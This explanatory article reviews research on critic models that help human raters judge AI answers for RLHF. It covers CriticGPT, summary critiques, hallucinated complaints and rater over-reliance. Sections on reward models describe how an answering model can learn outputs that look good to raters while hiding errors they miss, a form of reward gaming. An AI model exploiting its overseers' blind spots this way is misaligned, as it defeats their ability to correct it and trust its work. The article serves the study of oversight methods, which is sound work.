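# Critique-assisted raters and the flaws a critic model does not flag

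## How critic models came to assist human raters

Companies that build AI assistants pay people, called raters, to judge the assistants' answers, and they train the next version of the assistant on those judgments. Since about 2022, researchers have tried giving raters a critique of the answer, written by a second model called the critic. The critic reads the question and the answer and writes out what is wrong with the answer, usually in several comments that each concern one part of it. Rating with the critique in view is called assisted rating, and rating with only the question and the answer is called unassisted rating.

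A critic model is meant to catch mistakes that a hurried or less expert rater would miss, but the rater may then check only what the critic flags. Either way, the critic affects more than the single rating, because developers go on to use the ratings.

### From a rating to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater sees two or more answers to the same question and marks the better one, or gives each a score. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes such comparisons as a key part of the process. A model produces far more answers during training than people could read, so developers first use the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how good a rater would find an answer. The answering model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the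 answering model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described this as separating the "what" from the "how", since the reward model learns what to aim for from people's feedback, and the answering model learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

Training discourages a flaw less when fewer raters notice it. Developers commonly fit a reward model in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose the two answers are identical except that B has a bug. If no rater notices the bug, each answer wins half the time, the best-fitting d is 0, and training does nothing to discourage the bug. If one rater in ten notices and the rest choose at random, A wins 55% of comparisons and d is about 0.2. If half notice, A wins 75%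 and d is about 1.1, a penalty more than five times as large.

The bug can even earn a reward instead of a small penalty. If the buggy code is also shorter and tidier, 60% of the raters who miss the bug might prefer it. If only one rater in ten notices the bug, the buggy answer then wins 54% of the time and d turns negative. The reward model scores the bug as an improvement, and training pushes the answering model towards it. These numbers are made up to illustrate a real mechanism. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives as the reason for the whole line of work the risk that a model may learn to produce answers that look good to people but contain errors they systematically miss.

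Small biases in the reward reach finished products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a habit of the company's models, putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, to one reward signal designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal scored answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit spread to answers where nobody had asked for the personality, and OpenAI later found many examples of it in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The goblins were harmless and drew many complaints because users could see them, but a security hole that raters can't see doesn't draw complaints like that.

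### Why checking is easier than finding

The case for critics is that checking a reported flaw takes less effort than finding it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's code converted the requested path to an absolute one and used startswith() to test whether it began with "/safedir". This looks right, but "/safedir_private/passwords" also passes the test, even though it is in a different directory. The critic model, CriticGPT, flagged the line, noting that a user could get around the check with a similarly named directory or a symlink (a directory entry that redirects to another location). It recommended os.path.commonpath(), which compares whole directory names, or a more robust method.

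A rater who has never thought about this trick can confirm the complaint about directory names in a minute by trying one path. To think of it unprompted, a rater would have to know the trick already or be unusually suspicious of string comparisons. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) stated the general assumption that evaluating the assistance has to be simpler than evaluating the original answer, as verifying a bug is easier than finding one.

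Leike and colleagues had assumed more broadly that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They supported this with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They noted that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is about as hard as answering it, because there is so little to inspect, but that judging becomes easier than answering if the user also asks for an explanation. Similarly, a critique that comments on a particular line of code gives the rater something to test, which a bare verdict of "this code is unsafe" would not.

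The advantage covers only flaws that somebody has stated. A rater who confirms the complaint about startswith() learns nothing about the rest of the program. For example, when the same snippet rejects a path, it raises FileAccessError, which is not a built-in Python exception. Unless the rest of the program, which the published figure cuts off, defines that exception, the function will stop with an unrelated error instead of the intended message. The comment in the figure flags only the path check, so the exception, if undefined, is an unflagged flaw.

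### From the 2018 proposals to CriticGPT

The idea of using AI to help people judge AI came before any working critic model. Three proposals appeared in 2018. In debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two models argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person works with copies of a model on pieces of a problem too large for the person alone, and the next model learns from the result. Critic models belong most directly to the third proposal, recursive reward modeling.

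Leike and colleagues described a repeated procedure in which people first use ordinary reward modeling to train an agent on a task narrow enough for them to judge unaided. That agent then helps people judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. In their example, an agent writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing every draft would take far too long, so helper agents summarize the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop. People can train each helper separately because its job is simpler than writing a novel. With each round, people leave more of the detailed evaluation to machines.

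They also saw a weakness in the method, which requires the person to split the evaluation into parts that together cover everything. If the parts leave out some aspect of the work, the new agent might change that aspect in any way, including for the worse, because its reward doesn't depend on it. They suggested using agents for this step as well, with one proposing how to divide up the evaluation and another criticizing the division by naming what it omits. They left open whether a helper's mistakes would grow or shrink from one round to the next.

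OpenAI's summarization study was the first substantial trial of using critiques to assist human raters. Saunders and colleagues trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries that each covered one topic in a passage. Raters who saw eight model-written critiques per summary found about 50% more flaws than a control group that saw none. The study was a proof of concept on an easy task, since people understand summaries quite well and took only about ten minutes to judge one.

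With CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code and to data from the pipeline that trained ChatGPT, and they changed how the critic learns. They paid raters to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The same raters then compared several critiques of the altered program, marking whether each one caught the inserted bug, how comprehensive it was, and whether it contained nitpicks (true complaints too small to matter) or problems that did not exist. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the raters' overall ranking, then trained the critic against that reward model. The critic is therefore a product of RLHF, and what it brings up depends partly on what earlier raters valued in a critique.

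To test assisted work, the researchers pre-filled the rater's response form with the critic's comments. Raters could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. On bugs that an earlier rater had caught in ordinary work, assisted raters wrote more comprehensive critiques than raters working alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented problems than the critic's own.

McAleese and colleagues called this "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling. They had not compared an answering model trained on assisted ratings with one trained on unassisted ratings, because that would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but warned that critics can introduce new biases while removing some human ones, and that a consistent new bias in the ratings could make RLHF work worse. The day before the paper's date, OpenAI had announced that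 it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT‑like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline".

### Raters in 2025 and 2026

Human ratings are now one training signal among several. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it updated ChatGPT by fine-tuning on ideal responses from people or existing models, then running reinforcement learning "with reward signals from a variety of sources". Developers can often evaluate code and mathematics without a rater, by running the program against tests or comparing the final answer with a known one. For other tasks, a model can do the rating, sometimes using a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer must contain.

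AI raters have become accurate enough to change the human rater's job. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), an AI rater and people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the humans was right 80.6% of the time. The humans did better only on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, scoring 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. Sending people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Under this division, humans see only the hardest cases, about one in seven, where a model's advice is also least reliable.

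Reward models now write critiques too. The prompt template in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) has the reward model write a short critique of two answers before it picks one. In *CriticGen* (2026), a single model scores its answer against a rubric specific to the question, explains the weaknesses and rewrites the answer. No rater reads these critiques, but people can still set the standard. *EnGRICH* (2026) evaluates such reward models by turning a person's written feedback into a checklist and matching the model's claims against it. The score is 2M / (a + h), where M is the amount of matching, a is the number of claims and h is the number of checklist items. A model that makes four claims and matches all four items on a checklist scores 1. If it also reports a real fifth flaw that the person overlooked, a rises to 5, M stays at 4, and the score drops to 0.89.

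Large developers still use human preferences. In its July training summary for Gemini under EU rules, Google (2026) lists "human-preference data" among the material for the later stages of training, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic does not say whether those workers see an AI critique while they choose.

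OpenAI has become vaguer about the role of human raters. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI (2026) still listed information from "human trainers" among its training data. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published five months later, describes reinforcement learning but does not mention trainers. Elsewhere, the card attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in grading, without explaining who or what does the grading. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the company, its vendors and experienced professionals create data for the model, but the EU form behind that summary has no question about how people rate answers. These documents do not show that OpenAI has stopped using raters, or explain what became of the plan to give them critics.

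This kind of secrecy is widespread. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what they make public. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the most opaque topics. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the same index, OpenAI scored zero on disclosing where its human-made data comes from, what instructions it gives the people who make it, and how it treats them. Outsiders can't tell whether assisted rating is now routine or developers have largely skipped it in favour of AI raters, so the main evidence on how critiques affect the people who read them comes from experiments.

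### Three questions to keep apart

Those experiments bear on three questions, and a good result on one can easily be mistaken for a good result on all of them. The first is whether raters report more real flaws with a critique than without. The path check is the hopeful case, a hole that many would have missed. The second is whether raters also accept hallucinated flaws, which are problems the critic claims to find but the answer does not have. If the critic had falsely claimed that os.path.abspath() cannot handle relative paths, a rater in a hurry might have marked the answer down for it. The third is whether raters miss real flaws that the critique leaves out and that they would have found alone, such as the undefined exception. This can happen even when the total number of reported flaws rises, because the flagged flaws can increase the total while raters search less themselves.

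## How many more flaws assisted raters find

Raters who can see a critique report more flaws than raters who can't. OpenAI's researchers found this with summaries in 2022 and with code in 2024, and later experiments had the same result. It is less clear whether the raters' judgments improve, because a critique can help in three ways that don't always occur together.

If a rater reads a critique of the /safedir program and adds that a variable name is clumsy, they have reported more flaws. If they add the hole in the path check, they have reported a more serious flaw. If they are choosing between this program and one with a sound path check, and the critique changes their pick to the sound one, their final judgment has improved. When developers train a reward model on comparisons, only the pick goes into the training data, so a longer or more serious list of flaws affects the reward model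 only if it changes picks. A rater might list five extra nitpicks, or the same serious bug in both programs, and still make the same choice.

### Eight critiques beside a summary

In one example from the summarization study by Saunders and colleagues, the passage is about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the request is to summarize the setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom. But the king turns out to be "Minecraft Steve" at the end of the passage, so a helpful critique is that the summary should mention the video game setting.

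The main experiment used longer passages, very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, so that critiques would make more of a difference. Each question had three summaries as answers: one by the researchers' best model, one by a person doing the task honestly, and one by the same person trying to mislead. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong but slow to see through, for instance because it contradicted something the text only implied. Its writer also recorded the flaw. Six raters who had not seen the passage before then each judged one of the three summaries, either with or without critiques. They had no time limit and were told to write down as many different flaws as they could think of. They also scored the summary from 1 to 7.

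Assisted raters saw up to eight critiques, written by the same model that wrote the first kind of summary. The researchers removed duplicates and sorted the rest by the model's estimate of how likely a person was to find each one valid and helpful. Raters could click a button to copy a critique into their form and then edit it, but they edited the text only 15.3% of the time.

Assisted raters reported about 50% more flaws, and the increase held for more than one kind of summary. On the model's summaries, unassisted raters found at least one flaw 54% of the time, and assisted raters 78%. The average score for those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

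Most of the extra flaws were small. Raters labelled each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, each level meant to be about twice as bad as the one before. Assisted raters reported more flaws at every level, but the biggest increase was in minor ones. They mostly complained about missing content, and reports that a summary was inaccurate increased only modestly. A short summary always leaves something out, so a critic can nearly always complain about missing content. Saunders and colleagues conceded that some of the flaws found with assistance were unimportant or nitpicky.

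The misleading summaries give better evidence about serious flaws. Their writers had recorded the planted flaw in advance, so raters couldn't do well on this measure by accepting every critique they were shown. Assisted raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time and unassisted raters 27% of the time, each with a standard error of about 5 points. If the two figures are independent, the gain of 18 points has a standard error of about 7, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 32 points. The gain is very likely real, but raters with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The writers also judged whether the flaws that raters reported were valid, and the valid share barely changed with assistance.

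An earlier run of the experiment varied how many critiques raters saw:

| Critiques shown | Flaws reported | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.3 |

With eight critiques, raters reported 77% more flaws than with none, in the same amount of time. The first four critiques added 0.32 flaws on average and the next four added 0.25, so the gain was slowing but had not stopped. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on how many critiques the experimenters choose to show. A critic that lists twenty quibbles could score higher on this measure than one that lists three grave errors, and comparing "50% more flaws" in one study with a percentage from another makes little sense without knowing how many comments the raters saw.

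The researchers also tried attaching supporting quotations to the critiques, with buttons that took the rater to the right place in the text. This saved a little under a minute but did not change the number of flaws found. Simply highlighting the words that a critique and the text shared saved almost as much time.

The fall in scores from 5.6 to 4.9 shows that critiques affected the scores as well as the lists of flaws. But nobody knew the correct scores, so nobody could say whether the lower scores were more accurate. A general fall may also not help training, which depends on the difference between two answers' scores. If critiques lower both scores by 0.7, the difference and the preference stay the same. Critiques improve the comparison only if they lower the worse answer's score more than the better answer's.

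### Pre-filled critiques of code

McAleese and colleagues used harder material and better-qualified raters. They took real requests from ChatGPT's training pipeline where at least half the lines of the answer were Python. Their raters came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' Python experience. The raters spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program and could run the code and consult reference manuals. The assisted raters' pre-filled forms held about four comments on average.

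The programs contained either inserted bugs or ChatGPT's own mistakes. The researchers asked contractors to check that a critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts. The inserted bugs were more severe than ChatGPT's own mistakes, which were more natural but easier to find, since a rater had already found each one.

In this experiment the raters' product was a written critique, so the researchers needed a way to grade critiques. They had other contractors compare four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written each one. The contractors scored every critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, two of which concern missed flaws:

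- Critique-bug inclusion is whether the critique caught one particular bug that the researchers had specified beforehand.
- Comprehensiveness is whether the critique covered every clear and severe problem in the program.

Critique-bug inclusion and comprehensiveness both resemble recall, the share of real flaws that get reported, but they can go wrong in different ways. Critique-bug inclusion has a definite answer, and contractors agreed about it more than about anything else on the form, but it covers only one bug. Comprehensiveness covers the whole program, but the score depends on how well the contractor understands the code. If the contractor also overlooks an undefined exception, a critique that omits it can still get full marks.

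Comprehensiveness covers only clear and severe problems, so the assisted raters' higher marks for it suggest that they reported more of the serious flaws. A plain count like the one in the summary experiment can't show this. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors also preferred the assisted critique overall in 60.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. The margin of error is about 2.4 points at 69% confidence, so the preference is clear but moderate.

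OpenAI's announcement described this result as people with CriticGPT's help outperforming people without it 60% of the time. The contractors were choosing between written critiques, and their instructions told them to reward concision as well as accuracy and coverage. Their preference doesn't show that assisted raters scored the code more accurately, because a rater could write the better critique and still give the code the same score.

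The critic working alone beat unassisted raters in 62.8% of comparisons, slightly more often than assisted raters did. The assisted raters' critiques were also no more comprehensive than the critic's own, though they contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks. The result on severe flaws could therefore have come about because raters passed on most of what the critic had found. That may satisfy developers who only want better data, but it is weak evidence that people and critics together find flaws that neither finds alone.

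Part of the gain may also have come from raters being more careful. When McAleese and colleagues looked into why raters did worse than the models, they put short reviews first, ahead of gaps in knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Saunders and colleagues made a similar remark about their summaries. Their critic had learned from the same pool of raters it was helping, so in effect it prompted them to be more careful. If short reviews are the problem, different instructions or better pay might close some of the gap without a critic.

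In a test closer to ordinary rating, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had marked "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, another rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of cases, this rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless.

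The 24% covers only answers where the critic had claimed a problem, while the 6% apparently covers answers rated flawless in general, so it would be wrong to treat the difference as a straightforward fourfold gain.

 Some of the gap therefore reflects which answers the critic picked out. Nor did anyone check independently that the lower ratings were right.

### Picking the better answer

Both teams also tried to measure final judgments directly, and in both cases critiques from a model made no significant difference.

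Saunders and colleagues first tested critiques by giving them to raters who were comparing answers, with the pooled judgment of five unassisted raters as the correct result. Human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Model-written critiques improved it only slightly, within the noise, although assisted raters were faster. Detecting any effect took far more effort and labelling than in the flaw-finding task, so the researchers switched to that task.

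The success of the human-written critiques shows that a good enough critique can improve a rater's choice, and that the test could detect the improvement. The model may just not have been good enough in 2022, since raters in a separate evaluation had found its critiques much less helpful than people's. The scoring was also biased against assistance, because if a critique alerts a rater to a flaw that all five unassisted raters overlooked, the rater's correct choice may be counted as a mistake.

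McAleese and colleagues avoided that problem by using competitive programming, where tests establish which solutions work. They paired a solution that passed with one that failed, and showed contractors a critique of each. The contractors had twenty minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. Assisted contractors did slightly better than unassisted ones, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers called their results "broadly negative". Contractors had plenty of room to improve, since their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

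They attributed the result to a mismatch in computing effort. ChatGPT could rarely solve problems this hard, so they had to sample many solutions to get one that worked, while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug in the failing solution. The critic was also an early version, without the search procedure that later made CriticGPT's critiques more thorough. They expected the same test to become informative once critics improved.

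Even with a better critic, some difficulties with comparisons would remain, because finding more flaws in both answers doesn't settle which is better. A rater who sees critiques of both may get complaints about the good one too, and then has to work out which complaint is fatal. Saunders and colleagues listed this among the limits of their own work, noting that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a poor one.

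### Later tests with human raters

The critic in the 2022 experiment was a fine-tuned model in the style of GPT-3, and the one in the 2024 experiment belonged to the GPT-4 family, so we can infer little from the bugs they missed about what a critic can find in 2026. How people use a critique may have changed less. Later experiments provide some evidence on this, though most of them tested a somewhat different kind of help.

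*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to a repeat of the code experiment. The researchers planted 48 problems in twelve small Java and Python programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a GPT-4 review, and the rest starting from an ideal review that listed exactly the planted problems. The researchers passed off the ideal reviews as automatically generated.

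Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported 11.8 issues on average, against 7.7 for those who started from nothing. Both groups reported a median of 50% of the planted problems, and GPT-4's reviews had already contained 42% of them on average. Two outside developers graded the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. The assisted developers therefore reported about four more issues per program, but they didn't catch more of the most serious kind or save any time.

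This null result is uncertain. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of finding a planted problem are almost exactly the same with GPT-4's review as without it, but the standard error is so large that the review could plausibly have halved or doubled those odds. Developers given the ideal review usually reported every planted problem. Whether developers caught more of the serious flaws depended heavily on whether their review contained those flaws, so a critic much better than GPT-4 should bring results closer to those with the ideal review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, still cites the pattern of developers finding more minor problems but no additional serious ones as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

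*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested something close to a pre-filled critique. Professional translators marked the errors in German translations and scored each passage out of 100. For some translators, a system based on GPT-4 had already marked likely errors. Those translators ended up with 1.63 marked errors per passage, compared with 0.45 for translators who started without these marks, and their average score was 76.7 instead of 81.8. The system alone had marked 1.51 errors per passage.

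Assisted translators also classed 46% of their errors as major, compared with 37% for unassisted translators, or about 0.75 major errors per passage against 0.17. The apparent gain in serious flaws is large, but the system supplied a severity label with each mark and classed 45% as major, so the translators may have mostly kept its labels. Assisted translators also agreed with each other more about the scores. This is useful if the marks are right, but two people who start from the same marks will tend to agree even where the marks are wrong.

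Some of the gain from critic assistance might come from a second look of any kind. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters revised existing error marks on translations. The marks came from the same rater, another rater or an automatic system. Raters changed the automatic marks the most, and the researchers found evidence that a main benefit of the second round was catching errors missed in the first. An assisted rating is also a second pass, because the critic has already checked the answer. Comparing it with a single unassisted pass therefore credits the critic with flaws that a second person might also have found.

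The largest recent experiments measured final judgments, but they gave raters suggested answers or partly completed subtasks instead of critiques. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. They improved mainly by adopting right answers, and much less by catching wrong ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct, and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where the model was wrong.

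Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 416 raters and 3,957 items that included factual questions, signs of deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority answer of three unassisted raters was right 62.5% of the time. Raters were right 61.7% of the time when a model gave them up to three candidate answers to choose from, and 64.5% when a model split the task into parts and filled in most of them. The effects varied widely between sets of questions. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on a set about bias, but the candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions.

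On items that the model got wrong on its own, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. It rose on items that the model got right. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so they don't prove that the help caused the changes, but the pattern fits raters moving towards the model's own answers.

A critique might not have the same effect, because it gives the rater reasons to doubt an answer rather than an answer to adopt. A rater who relies too much on critiques will tend to make the opposite mistake and mark down answers that were fine.

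## When raters accept flaws that are not there

A rater accepts a hallucinated flaw when they treat it as real. They might copy the complaint into their own list of flaws, lower the answer's score because of it, or prefer a different answer. Suppose a critique invents a bug in one of two equally good answers. If one rater in five believes it and the rest choose at random, the criticized answer loses 60% of comparisons, and the best-fitting reward model scores it about 0.4 lower than the other.

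Raters who work alone also report flaws that aren't there, so the harm done by a critique is the difference in how often assisted and unassisted raters do this. Measuring it requires someone who knows which flaws are real, and the main experiments on critiques mostly lacked such a judge.

### Invented, trivial and overstated complaints

McAleese and colleagues show only part of the /safedir program in the figure with the path check, and FileAccessError looks undefined there. A longer version in an appendix defines the exception near the top. A rater who saw only the figure and complained that the exception was undefined would have reported a flaw that is not there.

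Raters can easily make this mistake about anything that seems to be missing, because checking can mean reading everything else. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. An AI reviewer's claim that some code lacked a check seemed correct to one expert, who admitted to not having read all the code. The check might have been in the unread part.

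The longer /safedir program does have a modest flaw that CriticGPT's comments don't mention. When the file doesn't exist, the function prints "File not found." and returns None, but the example code at the end still prints "File accessed successfully."

CriticGPT's other comments on the program are weaker than the one about the path check. One is that opening the file in read mode ignores people who might need to write to it. The request didn't mention writing, so this is a nitpick at most. The same comment also includes a warning against opening files "without a specific mode", but the code specifies one.

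Another comment warns that printing the text of an error can expose sensitive details. That could matter on a public server, but it is much less serious than the flaw in the path check, and McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstates the severity of the program's other issues. The complaint may also be false, because the line printed in the appendix lacks the curly brackets that Python needs to insert the error's text, so it would show only the letter "e". If ChatGPT wrote the line that way, no details can leak and the complaint is hallucinated, but if the brackets were lost in typesetting, the complaint is true but overstated.

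These distinctions matter more for a list of flaws than for a score. A complete list can include nitpicks, and overstated flaws if their severity is corrected, but not hallucinated flaws. But taking two points off for the read mode distorts a score as much as taking two points off for a hallucinated bug. People also overstate flaws without a critic's help. In a sample from Saunders and colleagues, an unassisted rater recorded a major error because a summary said the narrator walked to a cart, when in the story she ran.

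The second program in the CriticGPT appendix encrypts and decrypts text. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on it is hallucinated, but they don't say which. One comment is that the program ignores the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering. This flaw is real, because the decryption function never checks the tag. Another comment is that the program should import its encryption library under the "preferred namespace" Cryptodome instead of Crypto. This is probably the hallucinated one, because the pycryptodome package installs itself as Crypto, and only a separate edition of the library uses the name Cryptodome. The comment is still partly right, because an outdated library also uses the name Crypto, and it clashes with pycryptodome if someone installs both.

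A rater can confirm a real bug with one input that makes the program fail. To reject an invented bug, they have to convince themselves that no input triggers it, or know enough to see why the complaint is wrong. For the encryption program, that means knowing the details of one library's packaging. The argument that checking a complaint is easier than finding a flaw therefore works best when the complaint is true.

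### The validity check on misleading summaries

Raters who see many critiques might accept some bad ones, so Saunders and colleagues had the writers of the misleading summaries judge the reported flaws. The writers accepted 71% of the flaws reported by assisted raters and 73% of those reported by unassisted raters.

The number of invalid flaws rose considerably, though. Raters reported 0.62 valid flaws per summary without critiques and 0.96 with them. Dividing by the valid shares gives totals of about 0.85 and 1.35 reported flaws per summary. For every 100 summaries, this means:

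| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 85 | 135 |
| Judged valid | 62 | 96 |
| Judged invalid | 23 | 39 |

Assistance added about 34 valid flaws and 16 invalid ones per 100 summaries. Roughly a third of the extra flaws were therefore invalid, and the number of invalid flaws grew by about 70%. These figures are rough, because the valid counts alone have standard errors of 7 and 9.

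Whether the steady rate of false flaws or their growing number matters more depends on how developers use the ratings. Someone who works through the list to fix each flaw wastes about the same share of their time as before. But if every reported flaw lowers the answer's score, the answer gets 70% more undeserved deductions and 55% more deserved ones.

The writers were well placed to judge validity, since they knew the text and had planted the main flaw themselves. But each was judging criticism of their own work, and nobody else judged the same critiques for validity. A flaw could also be minor and still count as valid. When raters compared critiques for helpfulness, they agreed only about 75% of the time, and another judge might well have given different verdicts.

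In one published sample, raters assessed summaries of what an article about converts to Orthodox Judaism says is forbidden. The honest summary said the article implies that bowing down to idols is bad. The critic model produced an objection that the article does not imply this. The rater accepted the objection, even though the model's own estimate of the objection's helpfulness, displayed next to it, was only 0.09.

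In the misleading version, the writer kept the sentence about idols but left out that a convert had got into trouble for wearing trousers and leaving her hair uncovered. The critic called the idols sentence incorrect and also mentioned the trousers and the hair, and another rater copied the whole comment as a major error. Neither "valid" nor "invalid" fully describes this comment, because it includes the planted flaw but also objects to a sentence the writer evidently thought was accurate.

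The check also covered only summaries with a planted flaw. The researchers made their critic produce a critique even for a perfect answer, which has no real flaws to report. The valid share could therefore be much lower for good answers, where a false complaint does the most harm.

### What raters delete and what they keep

In the code experiment by McAleese and colleagues, the critic alone produced critiques with nitpicks or invented bugs much more often than people working alone did, and assisted raters fell in between. Assisted raters often deleted pre-filled comments and often kept them unchanged, but less often edited comments or added their own.

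The assisted raters seem to have chosen sensibly which of the critic's claims to delete. McAleese and colleagues varied the length of the critic's critiques, and the longer ones covered more real problems but also contained more false or trivial claims. The critic alone did not match the assisted raters' combination of coverage and accuracy at any length the researchers tried.

Some of the gap between assisted and unassisted raters may come from the number of comments they made. Assisted raters made more, and contractors marked whether a critique contained any fake problem. If one comment in ten is fake, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing at least one fake, and one with four comments has a 34% chance. Assisted raters could therefore be just as careful about each comment and still look worse. The contractors had no separate question about overstated flaws.

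Reviewers can be much choosier in their ordinary work. Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* that reviewers accepted only 8.1% of an AI tool's comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft.

Critics in 2026 still make false complaints, and some of the least reliable kinds of complaint are also hard for a rater to check. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged the complaints that AI reviewers made about copies of astrophysics and machine learning papers without planted errors. The panel found 3% of general complaints clearly false, compared with 30% of complaints about mathematics in the astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine learning papers.

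In this study too, the number and share of false complaints moved in opposite directions, this time with the number falling and the share rising. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 made 9 false complaints about the machine learning papers instead of 12, but its total complaints fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

A critic can also describe a program's behaviour correctly but wrongly call it a flaw. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of software patches. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a demonstration, such as an input and the output it produced. But the false alarms were mostly about behaviour that the official fix shares. A rater who ran such a demonstration could see what the critic described and wrongly conclude that the patch was bad.

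### A second look at "flawless" answers

Raters marked down 24% of "flawless" ChatGPT answers after reading a critique, while second raters marked down 6% without one. The critic's choice of answers could explain much of this gap.

Suppose unassisted second raters would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. The critic flags 200 of the 1,000, and raters who read its critiques mark down 48 of those, or 24%. If the critic had flagged answers at random, unassisted raters would have marked down 12 of the 200, so reading the critiques added 36. But the critic may be good at spotting suspicious answers. If its 200 include 40 of the 60 that unassisted raters would have marked down, reading the critiques added only 8. The numbers of answers are invented, but they illustrate how much the estimated effect of the critiques depends on which answers the critic flags. To separate the effect of the critiques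 from that of the selection, the researchers would have needed other raters to judge the flagged answers without seeing the critiques.

Even a critic that only picked out suspicious answers would be useful, since developers could send those answers to a second rater. McAleese and colleagues found that prioritizing answers whose critiques their reward model scored highly raised the chance of catching a problem and reduced hallucinations.

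Hiding the critiques would still not show which of the lower ratings were right. The 24% figure comes from raters saying that the critique had found a serious problem, and a rater who believed an invented problem would say the same. McAleese and colleagues write of "hundreds of errors" in the training data, but they had no answer key for these tasks. In the other 76% of cases, raters did not think the critique justified a substantially lower rating, so they weren't accepting everything the critic reported.

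### Errors planted on purpose

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed each of 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The workers marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, including the wrong ones, so they knew exactly which ones a worker should reject. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one.

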